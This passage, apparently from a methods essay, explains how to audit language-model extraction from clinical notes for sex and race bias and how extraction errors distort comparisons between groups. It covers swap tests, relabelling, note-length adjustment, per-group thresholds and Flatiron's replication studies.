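- one run of each: 0.30 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.40 = 46%

Rerunning the model on unchanged text changes its answer 45% of the time on average. Swapping the patient's sex raises this by only one percentage point, although it changes the chance of extraction by ten points. In general, the increase is the square of the change in that chance (here 0.10² = 0.01). A swap can therefore change a biased model's answers about as often as a rerun does.

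McNemar's test is better at detecting such an effect because it uses the direction of the changes. Random changes should go both ways equally often, so the test remains valid with one run of each version. It can still miss a bias that raises extraction in some notes and lowers it in others. To find that kind of bias, auditors need to run both versions of each note many times. But more runs do not replace more notes. Young and Matthews point out that with only six cases, their test could not give a p-value below 0.031, no matter how many times they ran each case.

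Rerunning unchanged text also does not control for the effect of editing it. In *Compared to What?* (2026), Yang, Levy and colleagues tested DeepSeek-R1 on 919 medical exam questions. It changed 14.9% of its answers when they changed the patient's gender and 14.1% when they paraphrased a sentence instead. They recommend comparing each swap with a paraphrase that alters about as many words. Only 5 of 120 tests were significant against such controls on another medical dataset, where an earlier study had reported sensitivity to gender and writing style. The same approach can detect gender bias, as it did when models guessed people's occupations from biographies.

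Guevara and colleagues describe no control for run-to-run variation or for rewording. They ran ChatGPT at temperature 0, so run-to-run variation probably explains little of its 21.5%. Rewording could explain much more. The example they gave GPT-4 to follow changes "Owner operator food truck" to "Asian woman owner operator of a food truck", which fixes the grammar as well as adding a race and a gender.

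### Labels that do not fit the note

Inserting a sex or race label can make a text read oddly, and the oddness itself may affect the model's answer. Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, put phrases such as "A 45-year-old Black male presents with" before exam questions and found that 20.3% of 5,400 answers changed. When a question did not open with an age, the program that added the phrases used 45, even if the case was about a newborn. The researchers therefore call their method a stress test rather than a clean causal test.

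*In the Name of Fairness* found that most of the name-finding tools it tested did worse when an inserted name clashed with the gender implied by the surrounding text. Auditors can reduce such mismatches by having clinicians read a sample of the altered notes without knowing which version is the original.

A swap also leaves most of the differences between groups' notes in place, such as how clinicians describe pain and which symptoms they record. Models can often detect race from such wording, so a model may still treat a note changed from "Black" to "White" as one about a Black patient. The test would then underestimate the effect of race.

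### When a swap test and a patient audit disagree

Sakib, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlations and Beyond*, compared real male and female patients, using Llama 3.1 70B to identify drug use from their social histories. Among patients who drank alcohol but had no documented drug use, the model wrongly recorded drug use for 71% of men and 54% of women. These percentages imply 74 of 104 men and 22 of 41 women, which gives a p-value of about 0.045 without correcting for the study's many comparisons. Qwen-72B made this mistake more often for women.

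Sakib and colleagues conclude that the models appear to use gender as a cue. They showed that alcohol was a cue by deleting mentions of it, which lowered Llama's error rate from 66% to 55%. The main article reports no equivalent test for gender, so the men's notes may instead have been harder.

Suppose the model wrongly records drug use in 80% of notes with a vague phrase such as "history of substance use" and in 40% of other notes, whatever the patient's sex. If 75% of men's notes and 35% of women's notes contain such a phrase, the error rates are:

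men: 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 70%

women: 0.35 × 0.80 + 0.65 × 0.40 = 54%

An audit of real patients would correctly show a 16-point gap between the sexes in how often the model is wrong. A swap test on the same notes would also be correct in showing no effect of sex, because it measures only how changing the stated sex affects the model's errors.

The swap test can also find a gap that the patient audit misses. This happens if the word "woman" lowers recall by 5 points but women's notes are clear enough to raise it by 5. A label may also have a large effect but appear in few notes. If the word "Black" lowers recall by 10 points but appears in only a tenth of Black patients' notes, it lowers recall for the whole group by 1 point.

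Researchers comparing drug use between men and women need the error rates from real notes, whatever their cause. If a developer is considering deleting each patient's sex before extraction, they need the swap test to find out whether that would help. In the drug-use example, it would leave the whole 16-point gap in place.

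## Tracing a gap to its cause and reducing it

When the stated sex or race does not explain a gap, the cause may lie in the notes, the reference labels or an unlucky sample, and auditors should check each separately. They should start with the labels, because wrong labels would distort every later check. A sensible order is to recount the errors by hand, re-annotate disputed cases with demographic information hidden, compare the groups' notes and adjust for any differences, and then run a second system on the same notes.

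Suppose a model finds a condition in 450 of 500 White patients (0.90) and 160 of 200 Black patients (0.80). The 10-percentage-point gap has a p-value below 0.001, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Reading the errors and checking the labels

The auditors first read the notes of the 90 patients whose condition the model missed. Some of these misses may be scoring errors. In *A comparative analysis of large language models versus traditional information extraction methods*, the Minnesota study of COVID symptoms, LLaMA2 sometimes wrote "difficulty taking a deep breath" instead of the allowed answer, "shortness of breath". A program that requires an exact match would count that as a miss. Fine-tuning the model on labeled notes solved the problem.

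Other errors are real misreadings. All the Minnesota systems took "Mild diarrhea today, kaopectate resolved" to mean that the patient had no diarrhea. *Clinical Information Extraction From Notes of Veterans With Lymphoid Malignancies* (He, Moldenhauer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the software often extracted cancers from blank forms that listed a disease next to an unticked box.

A list of errors can explain a gap only if the auditors also compare error rates between groups. If many of one group's misses involve an odd abbreviation, the abbreviation helps explain the gap only if it is more common in that group's notes or the model handles it worse there. The Minnesota researchers sorted their examples by symptom rather than by patient group, so the examples show how the systems fail but not why they fail more often for some patients.

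Next, new annotators relabel the disputed notes without seeing the patient's sex or race, the original label or the model's answer. Guellil and colleagues warn that differences in how clinicians write about groups could affect annotation as well as the model. Deleting racial terms probably hides race from people better than from models, since the physicians tested by Adam and colleagues guessed race little better than chance from notes with those terms removed.

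Suppose the new annotators find that the notes do not document the condition for 5 of the 50 "missed" White patients and 12 of the 40 "missed" Black patients. Recall becomes 450/495, or 0.91, for White patients and 160/188, or 0.85, for Black patients. Wrong labels therefore caused about four points of the ten-point gap in recall.

Label errors are common enough to matter, as Nachbar and colleagues found when they rechecked their database. Preston, Wei and colleagues (*Toward structuring real-world data*, 2023) trained an older kind of neural network to fill in a cancer registry from patients' notes. They reread 50 of its errors on the site of the tumor and found that many of the registry's labels were wrong. They estimated that the model's true score, an average of precision across levels of recall, was about 92% instead of 77%. That estimate may be too favorable, because rereading only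 a model's errors can hardly lower its score.

### Comparing the notes and adjusting for differences

The auditors in the example still have a gap of 6 points. They divide the corrected data by note length:

| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Longer notes | 375 of 396 (0.95) | 89 of 94 (0.95) |
| Short notes | 75 of 99 (0.76) | 71 of 94 (0.76) |
| All | 450 of 495 (0.91) | 160 of 188 (0.85) |

At each length, the model does equally well for both groups. But half of the Black patients have short notes, compared with a fifth of the White patients. To adjust for this, the auditors can reweight the White patients so that half of them have short notes too:

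0.5 × 0.947 + 0.5 × 0.758 = 0.852

Recall for Black patients is 0.851, so note length accounts for almost all of the remaining gap. Real data rarely give such a clear result, but note length can matter this much, as it did when Li and colleagues had GPT-4o rate depression.

A note's format can also matter. The Minnesota study's rule-based system found 785 symptoms in the section on the patient's current illness when the notes kept their formatting, and 424 when they did not. If one group's notes more often came from a clinic whose software strips out formatting, the system would miss more of that group's symptoms.

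Sites can also differ in how they label the same disease. Preston and colleagues trained a model in Oregon that scored 87% on tumor type there, 81% in Washington and 78% in other states. Much of the drop occurred because registrars used broader or narrower names for the same cancer. A pooled audit would therefore show a gap for any group whose patients lived mostly in Washington.

*Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that even the best possible model will generally perform differently across groups whose data differ. Extraction resembles what the paper calls covariate shift, in which the groups' notes differ but the right answer for a given note does not depend on the patient's group. Under covariate shift, a model that ignores race performs equally well on notes that match in every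 other respect. A gap that remained after perfect matching would mean that the model was using race or that the annotators had judged the same text differently for different patients.

No audit can match notes perfectly, so a gap that remains after adjusting for length may come from something the auditors did not measure, such as vague wording. Explaining a gap also does not remove its effect on patients. The model in the example still misses 15% of the Black patients with the condition and 9% of the White patients with it, but the auditors now know that they need to improve how it handles short notes.

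How patients are selected for an audit can also create or hide a gap. *Real-world evaluation of a transformer-based natural language processing system* tested software that finds patients' social circumstances in notes from a Florida health system. The researchers wanted half their sample to be Black, but Black patients answered the research survey less often and made up only 22.7% of it. If patients who answer surveys also tend to have clearer notes, the audit would overstate the software's accuracy, possibly by different amounts for each group. Pfohl and colleagues warn that when selection is biased, both simple and adjusted comparisons may be invalid without assumptions about how the selection worked.

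### Running a second system on the same notes

If a gap appears in one system but not in an unrelated one, the first system is probably at fault. If both show it, the notes, the labels or chance become more likely explanations. The Minnesota study allows this check. It fine-tuned two Llama models to find 14 symptoms and compared them with BioMedICUS, which uses rules and a large medical vocabulary and did not learn from the study's notes. These are the F1 scores for symptoms that patients had:

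| System | Asian | Black | White | White minus Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| LLaMA3 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.09 |
| BioMedICUS | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.09 |

The researchers attribute the Llama models' bias to insufficiently diverse training data and to notes that only one person had annotated. Neither factor explains why BioMedICUS has as large a gap. In addition, the notes with a single annotator were all in the training set and came from only 46 of its 351 patients.

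BioMedICUS scored higher than LLaMA2 in every demographic group, as the study concludes. But LLaMA2 had the smallest gap between White and Asian patients, even though the study also concludes that LLaMA2 in particular struggled with equity. A hospital that switched from LLaMA2 to BioMedICUS would get better data for everyone without narrowing that gap.

All three systems do worst for Asian patients, but they were tested on the same patients' notes, so one unlucky sample would lower all three scores. The test set had about 151 patients of known race, and 6.5% of them, or roughly ten, were Asian.

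The study gives no intervals for the groups, but its other results allow a rough estimate. In the whole test set, the 95% interval for LLaMA3's F1 on a single symptom is typically about 9 points either way. For the ten Asian patients instead of all 151, it would be about 3.9 times as wide. Averaging over 14 symptoms would narrow it by a factor of 3.7 at most. The score for Asian patients is therefore uncertain by at least 9 points either way, which is as large as the gap.

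The labels are also in doubt. The three annotators' agreement (kappa) was 0.68, and the study does not report it by race. Re-annotating ten patients' notes would take little time. The team had already used an earlier system to monitor more than 83,850 COVID patients, so it could probably also have found more Asian patients' notes to annotate.

A shared gap does not prove that the notes cause it, because a rule-based system can have weaknesses of its own. The software built by He and colleagues, which follows rules they wrote with clinicians, found 93% of mentions of the main diagnosis in White veterans' notes and 85% in Black veterans' notes (p = 0.001). For substance use the gap was reversed, with 61% of mentions found in White veterans' notes and 76% in Black veterans' notes (p = 0.02). The p-values are probably too small, because the tests appear to have treated mentions in the same note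 as independent.

Auditors can look for the cause of a gap by checking whether two systems miss the same cases. Suppose each system misses 20% of Black patients with a condition. If their errors were unrelated, both systems would miss only 4% of these patients (0.20 × 0.20). An overlap close to 20% would suggest that certain notes or labels are the problem, while an overlap near 4% would suggest that each system has its own weakness.

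### A gap that disappeared with more data

Preston and colleagues also found a gap in a very small group. In Oregon, their model identified the tumor site correctly for 69.6% of White patients and 48.3% (14 of 29) of Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander patients. The exact 95% interval for the smaller group runs from 29% to 67%, which just excludes the figure for White patients, so the gap would have been significant if it had been the only comparison. But the researchers compared every gender and ethnic group on several cancer attributes, and only this comparison failed the 80% rule.

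They first checked whether the model had relied on words that reveal ethnicity. They used another program to mark surnames, place names and similar words, and found that these made up less than 2% of the words the model weighted most heavily. This is weak evidence because ordinary words can also reveal race and, as the researchers acknowledge, such weights may not explain a model's decisions. A swap test would have been more direct.

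In a second, much stronger check, the researchers tested the model on patients from other states, with more than ten times as many in each group, and the difference fell to less than 3%. They concluded that the original gap was probably due to chance. With about 300 patients in the smaller group, the margin of error would be about 5 points, so the retest is good evidence against a general gap of 21 points. It doesn't rule out a smaller gap or a problem specific to Oregon.

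### Better prompts or more annotated data

When a gap is real, developers can try to improve the model. They can fine-tune it on many labeled examples or write a prompt with clearer instructions and a few examples. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* compared these approaches on 5,043 sentences from Boston discharge summaries:

| | Fine-tuned models | Prompted models |
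|---|---|---|
| Labeled sentences for training or examples | 3,543 | 32 |
| Best F1 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Average gap in recall by sex | 3.7 points | 0.6 points |
| Average gap in recall by race | 4.6 points | 1.0 point |

The gap by race is the largest difference between any racial group and the median group. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning favors groups that are common in the training data, while a prompted model depends less on that data. Prompting also requires much less annotation, but it produced more false alarms. The best prompted model had a precision of about 0.86, compared with 0.95 for the best fine-tuned model.

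The prompted models' racial gaps in recall are surprisingly small. The dataset had only 69 stigmatizing sentences about Asian patients. At a recall of 0.90, the standard error for that group is √(0.90 × 0.10/69), or 3.6 points, so chance alone should often produce gaps of several points. Yet no prompted model had a gap above 1.5 points in any setting. Other researchers should repeat the comparison before hospitals rely on it, preferably with newer models, because the study used small open models and its data rules did not allow cloud services.

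Prompt wording had a large effect on overall accuracy. Without any examples, the models averaged 69.4% with a simple question and 80.7% with a prompt that described typical stigmatizing language and pointed to the word in question. Changing a prompt is easy, but developers must then test every group again, because a change that helps one group may harm another. They should use new notes for that test, because if they try ten prompts and keep the one with the smallest gap, part of the improvement on the original notes will be luck.

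More annotated data should help most when a model was trained on few notes like those it gets wrong. Xue and colleagues first tested detectors of stigmatizing language trained on other records, which missed more of it in notes about gender-expansive patients. After training on the new notes, their best model still had lower recall for gender-expansive patients (0.78) than for others (0.85).

The gap in recall arose partly because the model had to find misgendering, such as calling a transgender woman "he". Misgendering counted as stigmatizing language and appeared only in notes about gender-expansive patients. When the researchers left it out of the definition, the gap was only about 1 point. More examples of misgendering might therefore help more than a larger random sample of notes.

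### A different threshold for each group

Many models give each possible answer a score from 0 to 1 and extract it if the score is at least 0.5. Lowering this threshold finds more true cases but causes more false alarms. Developers can set a different threshold for each group to make the error rates more equal. This avoids the work of retraining but requires scores, and the prompted models in the Boston comparison gave only yes-or-no answers.

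Xue and colleagues tried this with the aim of making false positive rates more equal. Their published percentages imply these counts in the test set:

| | Gender-expansive patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| False positives with one threshold | 7 of 27 notes (26%) | 6 of 59 notes (10%) |
| False positives with separate thresholds | 5 of 27 notes (19%) | 7 of 59 notes (12%) |

With the thresholds, the gap fell from 15.8 to 6.7 points, and overall accuracy hardly changed. But the improvement amounts to two fewer false alarms in one group and one more in the other. The 95% interval for the original gap runs from about −2 to 34 points, so the test set is too small to show that the thresholds helped. The researchers also chose the thresholds using the model's training notes, so the thresholds may not work as well on new notes.

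Xue and colleagues report that the gap in recall also nearly disappeared, but that does not fit these counts. If the model's scores stayed the same, gender-expansive patients had fewer false alarms because their threshold was raised, which cannot increase their recall, and the other patients had more because their threshold was lowered, which cannot reduce their recall. The gap in recall must therefore have stayed at 7 points or grown.

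The best argument for separate thresholds is that a common one is not necessarily neutral. If a model gives lower scores to equally clear statements in one group's notes, a lower threshold for that group corrects the error. There are several objections:

- The software must know each patient's group. Xue and colleagues point out that records of gender identity are often incomplete or wrong, and they call their method a proof of concept.
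- Two patients with identical notes could get different results because of their race or sex.
- Developers can make error rates equal by making the model worse for the group it serves better.
- Equal false positive rates can still leave precision unequal.

The cause of the gap also matters when choosing a threshold. In the short-notes example, lowering the threshold for all Black patients would add false alarms in their longer notes, where the model is already as accurate as it is for White patients. Lowering it for every patient's short notes would address the problem more directly and would not require knowing the patient's race.

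### Human review

People can check the cases where the model is weakest. In early tests by Preston and colleagues, registry staff needed one to two minutes to confirm or correct an answer when the software highlighted the relevant text. Checking answers this way works well for catching false alarms, but to find missed cases, reviewers also have to read notes in which the model found nothing.

Suppose the hospital in the example has people read every short note, and they find 95% of the cases in them. They would find 94 of the 99 White patients and 89 of the 94 Black patients with short notes. If the model reads the longer notes, recall would be 469/495 for White patients and 178/188 for Black patients, or 0.95 for both.

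The review would close the gap without using race, but the hospital would have to keep paying for it as long as it used the model. If one short chart in five documents the condition, reviewers would need to read about 965 charts to cover these 193 patients. At five minutes each, that would take about 80 hours. They should read each chart before seeing the model's answer.

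## What extraction errors do to later comparisons between groups

Even after better prompts or human review, some errors will remain in the extracted data, and researchers will use those data to compare patients' health and care. If the error rates differ between groups, which is called differential misclassification, the comparison can show a difference that does not exist, hide a real one or even reverse it.

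### How errors change the rates

Goldstein, Kahal and colleagues (2022), in *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research*, give a formula for how common a condition will appear when the recorded diagnoses are imperfect:

apparent rate = true rate × recall + (1 − true rate) × false positive rate

The first part counts the sick patients whom the model finds, and the second counts the healthy patients to whom it wrongly assigns the condition. Here are three invented comparisons of two groups:

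| Recall | False positive rate | True rates | Apparent rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.80 | 0 in both | 30% and 30% | 28.5% and 24.0% |
| 0.95 and 0.80 | 0 in both | 30% and 36% | 28.5% and 28.8% |
| 0.85 in both | 0.05 in both | 20% and 30% | 21% and 29% |

In the first comparison, the condition is equally common in both groups but appears 16% less common in the second group. In the next comparison, it is actually 20% more common in the second group, but the extracted data show almost no difference. A larger sample would not correct either error.

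The same errors affect care if a hospital uses the extracted data to invite patients to a clinic. Suppose each group has 1,000 patients, and 30% of the first group and 36% of the second need the clinic. The hospital would invite 285 patients from the first group and 288 from the second. These similar numbers would look fair, even though the hospital would miss 15 patients who need the clinic in the first group and 72 in the second.

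In the third comparison, the model performs equally well for both groups, but a true difference of 10 percentage points shrinks to 8. When error rates are the same in both groups, the measured difference equals the true difference multiplied by recall minus the false positive rate, here 0.85 − 0.05 = 0.80. A model can therefore pass a subgroup audit and still make a health disparity look smaller than it is. Without false positives, the measured rates would be 17% and 25.5%, which preserves the true ratio of 1.5 between the second group and the first.

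False positives matter most when a condition is rare. Suppose 2% of patients in each group have a condition and the model's recall is 0.90 for both, but its false positive rate is 1% in one group and 3% in the other. The apparent rates are 2.8% and 4.7%, so the condition looks 1.7 times as common in the second group, and an audit that compared only recall would have found no gap.

### Correcting for known errors

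Researchers who know the error rates can reverse the formula:

true rate = (apparent rate − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

For the second comparison in the table, this gives 0.285/0.95 = 30% and 0.288/0.80 = 36%, which are the true rates. In practice, recall is estimated from an audit and is uncertain. If auditors measured the recall of 0.80 in 70 patients, its 95% Wilson interval is 0.69 to 0.88, so the corrected rate could be from 33% to 42%.

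Goldstein and colleagues recommend a simulation that carries this uncertainty into the final result. They wrote it for diagnosis codes, but it works the same way for a language model's output:

1. In an annotated sample, estimate how likely patients in each group are to have the condition when the model's answer is yes, and when it is no.
2. Draw plausible values for these probabilities, given the size of the sample.
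3. Use them to simulate the true status of every other patient, then recalculate the difference between the groups.
4. Repeat many times and report the spread of results.

The method requires the annotated patients to resemble the rest of the dataset. Goldstein and colleagues also caution that it treats every simulated result as equally plausible, so it shows how much errors could matter but does not remove them. They argue that researchers should assume error rates differ between groups unless they have good evidence otherwise, because annotated samples are usually too small to show that the rates are equal.

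When a model is very accurate, calculating the worst-case effect of its errors may be enough. In *OncoLlama*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model to extract cancer stage from a London hospital's documents. Among 4,544 patients, each additional tenth on a deprivation scale raised the odds of advanced cancer at diagnosis by 3.7%. They report an F1 of 0.99 for stage and its date, but no error rates by deprivation.

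If the patients were spread evenly across the scale, that result means advanced cancer was about 4 points more common in the more deprived half. If the model got the stage wrong for 1% of all patients, and every error made someone in the more deprived half look sicker, the false difference would be 2 points. Extraction errors could therefore have exaggerated the finding but probably did not create it, as long as the F1 holds for all the documents in the study.

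### Replication analysis and the VALID framework

Researchers can also test the effect of errors directly. In a replication analysis, they run the same study once on model-extracted data and once on human-extracted data, then compare the estimates.

Much of the published work on this comes from Flatiron Health, an affiliate of the drug company Roche that supplies customers with data from cancer patients' records. The company has a commercial interest in showing that its extracted data are reliable. Estevez, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Reliability of Curated EHR-Derived Data*, describe its framework for checking them, called VALID, which a cancer informatics journal published in 2026. It has three parts:

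1. Measure the accuracy of each field against expert human abstraction.
2. Run automatic checks for contradictions and implausible values.
3. Compare the results of whole analyses with those from human-abstracted data or an outside source.

Researchers can do each part separately for different groups of patients. *Responsible AI in action* (Ryals, 2025) gives an example of an automatic check, using breast cancer patients who take drugs that target the HER2 protein. Their extracted test results should be HER2-positive, and Flatiron might check whether this holds at every age. Such checks need no annotation, so auditors can include every patient in a small group. But they detect only contradictions, so they would not catch a model that missed both the test result and the drug.

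The third part is necessary because a small accuracy gap between groups can widen when a study combines several fields. Suppose a study needs three correct fields for each patient, and the model gets each field right 95% of the time in one group and 90% in another. If the errors are independent, all three fields are right for 86% of patients in the first group and 73% in the second. The gap grows from 5 percentage points to 13.

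Errors in dates can also distort a study without changing any diagnosis. Cohen (2025) of Flatiron writes in *Can You Trust Real-World Data Extracted by a Large Language Model (LLM)?* that a date wrong by a few days can put events in the wrong order. If a model dated the spread of cancer two months late in one group, that group's survival after the spread would look two months shorter.

### Flatiron's breast cancer studies

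Flatiron Health's *Fairness by design* (2025) applied all three parts of VALID to a model that extracts breast cancer diagnoses and their dates. Recall was higher for Black patients than for White patients, and precision was higher for Latinx patients than for White patients. Recall was lower for patients aged 75 and over than for those aged 50 to 64. The extracted and human-abstracted datasets gave similar survival estimates.

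The company's summary calls the differences between groups "small but meaningful" without giving figures, so readers cannot judge how much they would affect a study. Higher recall for Black patients could also distort comparisons, because a diagnosis that is equally common across groups would look more common among them.

*Assessing Bias in LLM-Extracted Real-World Data*, a 2025 conference abstract by Mbah, Ho and colleagues from Flatiron, examined women with one type of metastatic breast cancer, meaning cancer that has spread to other parts of the body. It used data extracted by a language model for 25,055 patients and data extracted by people for 8,530. In each dataset, it compared how long different groups survived and how soon they had biomarker tests, which help doctors choose a treatment.

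The comparisons between groups use hazard ratios. A hazard ratio of 1.27 for death means that, at any given time, the death rate in one group is 1.27 times the rate in the other.

| Comparison | Model-extracted (95% interval) | Human-abstracted (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing, Black and White patients | 0.89 (0.84–0.93) | 0.91 (0.83–0.99) |
| Testing, most and least affluent areas | 1.23 (1.17–1.29) | 1.28 (1.17–1.40) |
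| Death, Black and White patients | 1.27 (1.19–1.36) | 1.34 (1.21–1.48) |
| Death, highest- and lowest-income areas | 0.75 (0.70–0.80) | 0.77 (0.69–0.86) |
| Death, living in a rural area | 1.14 (1.08–1.21) | 1.13 (1.02–1.26) |
| Death, living in a mostly Black area | 1.33 (1.24–1.43) | 1.38 (1.21–1.57) |

Every disparity has the same direction in the model-extracted data as in the human-abstracted data. Extraction by the model does not consistently shrink the disparities, since three of the six estimates are closer to 1 than the human-abstracted ones and three are further away. This is good evidence that a researcher using the model-extracted data would still have found these inequalities.

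Mbah and colleagues conclude that the results indicate "model fairness". They base this on how similar the hazard ratios are and whether their 95% intervals overlap.

Overlapping intervals do not show equivalence. Suppose the model-extracted data had given Black patients a hazard ratio for death of only 1.14. With the same relative precision, its interval would have run from 1.07 to 1.22, which still overlaps with the human-abstracted interval of 1.21 to 1.48. The extracted data would have passed the overlap test despite missing more than half of the excess risk.

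A better method is to put an interval around the ratio of the two estimates, here 1.27/1.34, or 0.95. If the two datasets cover different patients, the 90% interval runs from about 0.86 to 1.05. With an equivalence margin of 10% in either direction, the result would be inconclusive because the interval extends below the margin. At the lower limit, a true hazard ratio of 1.34 would appear as 1.15. Mbah and colleagues do not say whether the datasets share patients. If they do, the interval would probably be narrower.

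Intervals can also overlap when two estimates differ significantly. *Assessing Quality of a Large Language Model (LLM)-Derived Prostate Cancer Real-World Dataset*, another Flatiron abstract, by Ward, Qian and colleagues, reports median survival with one class of drugs as 25.3 months in model-extracted data (24.9 to 25.8) and 24.4 months in human-abstracted data (23.7 to 25.1). Ward and colleagues describe these as similar. If the datasets are independent, the difference of 0.9 months has a p-value of about 0.03 and a 90% interval of roughly 0.2 to 1.6 months. That difference may well be too small to matter, but the abstract states no margin for judging it.

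### What matching estimates can hide

Two datasets can also match because they contain the same errors. In the invented comparison with true rates of 30% and 36%, suppose the human abstractors, like the model, have a recall of 0.95 in the first group and 0.80 in the second. Both datasets will show rates of 28.5% and 28.8%, so the replication will look perfect even though neither dataset shows the true disparity.

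Flatiron's health equity advisory board raised this problem. Ryals, who also worked on the metastatic breast cancer study, reports that the board suggested examining bias in the human-abstracted data that Flatiron uses both to train and to evaluate its models. Ryals writes that the company has begun to act on the board's suggestions.

Researchers can also check whether human errors differ between groups. *Bridging the data latency gap* compared a cancer registry's entries for a genomic test score with a new manual reading of 675 reports. Mismatches were largely unrelated to patients' demographics, but with only 472 patients, the study could have missed modest differences.

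Extracted data can also be checked against an outside source. In *Extending the Validation of Accuracy*, Lhoste, Sujenthiran and colleagues compared Flatiron's extracted data on British prostate cancer patients with the national cancer registry. One-year survival for the most advanced stage was 85.4% in the extracted data and 84.3% in the registry, and the share of patients whose cancer had already spread at diagnosis was 18.6% and 16.4%. They give no results by race. Registries also contain errors, but those are less likely to match the model's errors than mistakes in its training data are.

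Different kinds of error can also cancel out. Goldstein and colleagues show that with a recall of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.90, a condition that affects 25% of patients will still appear to affect 25%, because the model misses as many patients as it wrongly flags. If the model made no errors on another group's notes, a comparison of the two groups' rates would be correct, even though the model missed 30% of the patients with the condition in the first group. Matching estimates therefore support using the data for that study, but they do not show that the model is equally accurate for everyone.

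### Using the same patients twice

When the two datasets cover different patients, any difference between their estimates combines extraction errors with chance. Flatiron could separate the two by running its model on the charts of the 8,530 patients that people had already abstracted. Researchers could then use the patient-level bootstrap and calculate both hazard ratios from each draw. Much of the chance variation would cancel out because the same patients contribute to both ratios.

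Dickerson and colleagues compared oncologists' data with models' data for the same patients, using 100 Stanford charts. The hazard ratio for death in hormone receptor-negative cancer compared with receptor-positive cancer was 1.86 (1.18 to 2.93) in the oncologists' data, and 1.66 (0.91 to 3.00) and 1.60 (0.87 to 2.91) in data from the two best models. Only the oncologists' result was significant. The estimates did not differ significantly from each other, but with 100 patients the test had little power.

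The models' intervals are also surprisingly wide, given how closely the best model matched the oncologists on receptor status. Their width depends largely on the number of deaths, and fewer than half the patients had a recorded date of death. One possible explanation is that the analyses handled the missing dates differently. If so, part of the discrepancy would come from the analysis rather than the extraction, and the replication would not isolate the effect of changing the data source.

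When a group is small, a few extraction errors can change the result of a comparison. *New method for determining breast cancer recurrence-free survival* tested algorithms simpler than language models and found that one gave a different hazard ratio for chemotherapy than chart review did, probably because only ten of the patients whose cancer returned had not had chemotherapy. A racial group with only ten recurrences would be just as sensitive to errors.

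### Replicating the seizure disparities with another model

The Pennsylvania seizure researchers, Xie and colleagues, used their fine-tuned language model to classify 84,675 visits by 25,612 patients. After adjustment for other characteristics, the odds of recent seizures were 33% higher for women than for men, 53% higher for patients with public insurance than for those with private insurance, and at least 22% higher for patients from lower-income areas. Black patients had worse outcomes than White patients before adjustment, but not after it (odds ratio 1.03, p = 0.66). The researchers replicated the study with a second language model instead of human-extracted data.

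When Ojemann and colleagues replaced that model with Llama 2, all but one of the significant findings remained, even though Llama 2 had seen no labeled examples and was less accurate on epilepsy specialists' notes (about 74%). The two models could still make the same error, for example if clinicians recorded seizures less clearly for some patients.

The one finding that differed concerned women. Ojemann and colleagues write that Llama 2 classified women as seizure-free too rarely, or men too often. But either error would make women look worse off and strengthen the original finding, so it is hard to see why the finding was no longer significant. They say the cause is unclear and plan to investigate it.

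A fairly modest gap in recall could hide a difference of this size. Suppose men really had recent seizures at 50% of visits and women at 57%, making women's odds 33% higher. If a model had a false positive rate of 0.15 for both sexes, but a recall of 0.85 for men and 0.76 for women, the two rates would look equal. The original finding's p-value of 0.00000003 does not rule out such unequal errors. Annotating a sample of the visits on which the two models disagreed, with equal numbers of women and men, would show which model was wrong more often for each sex.
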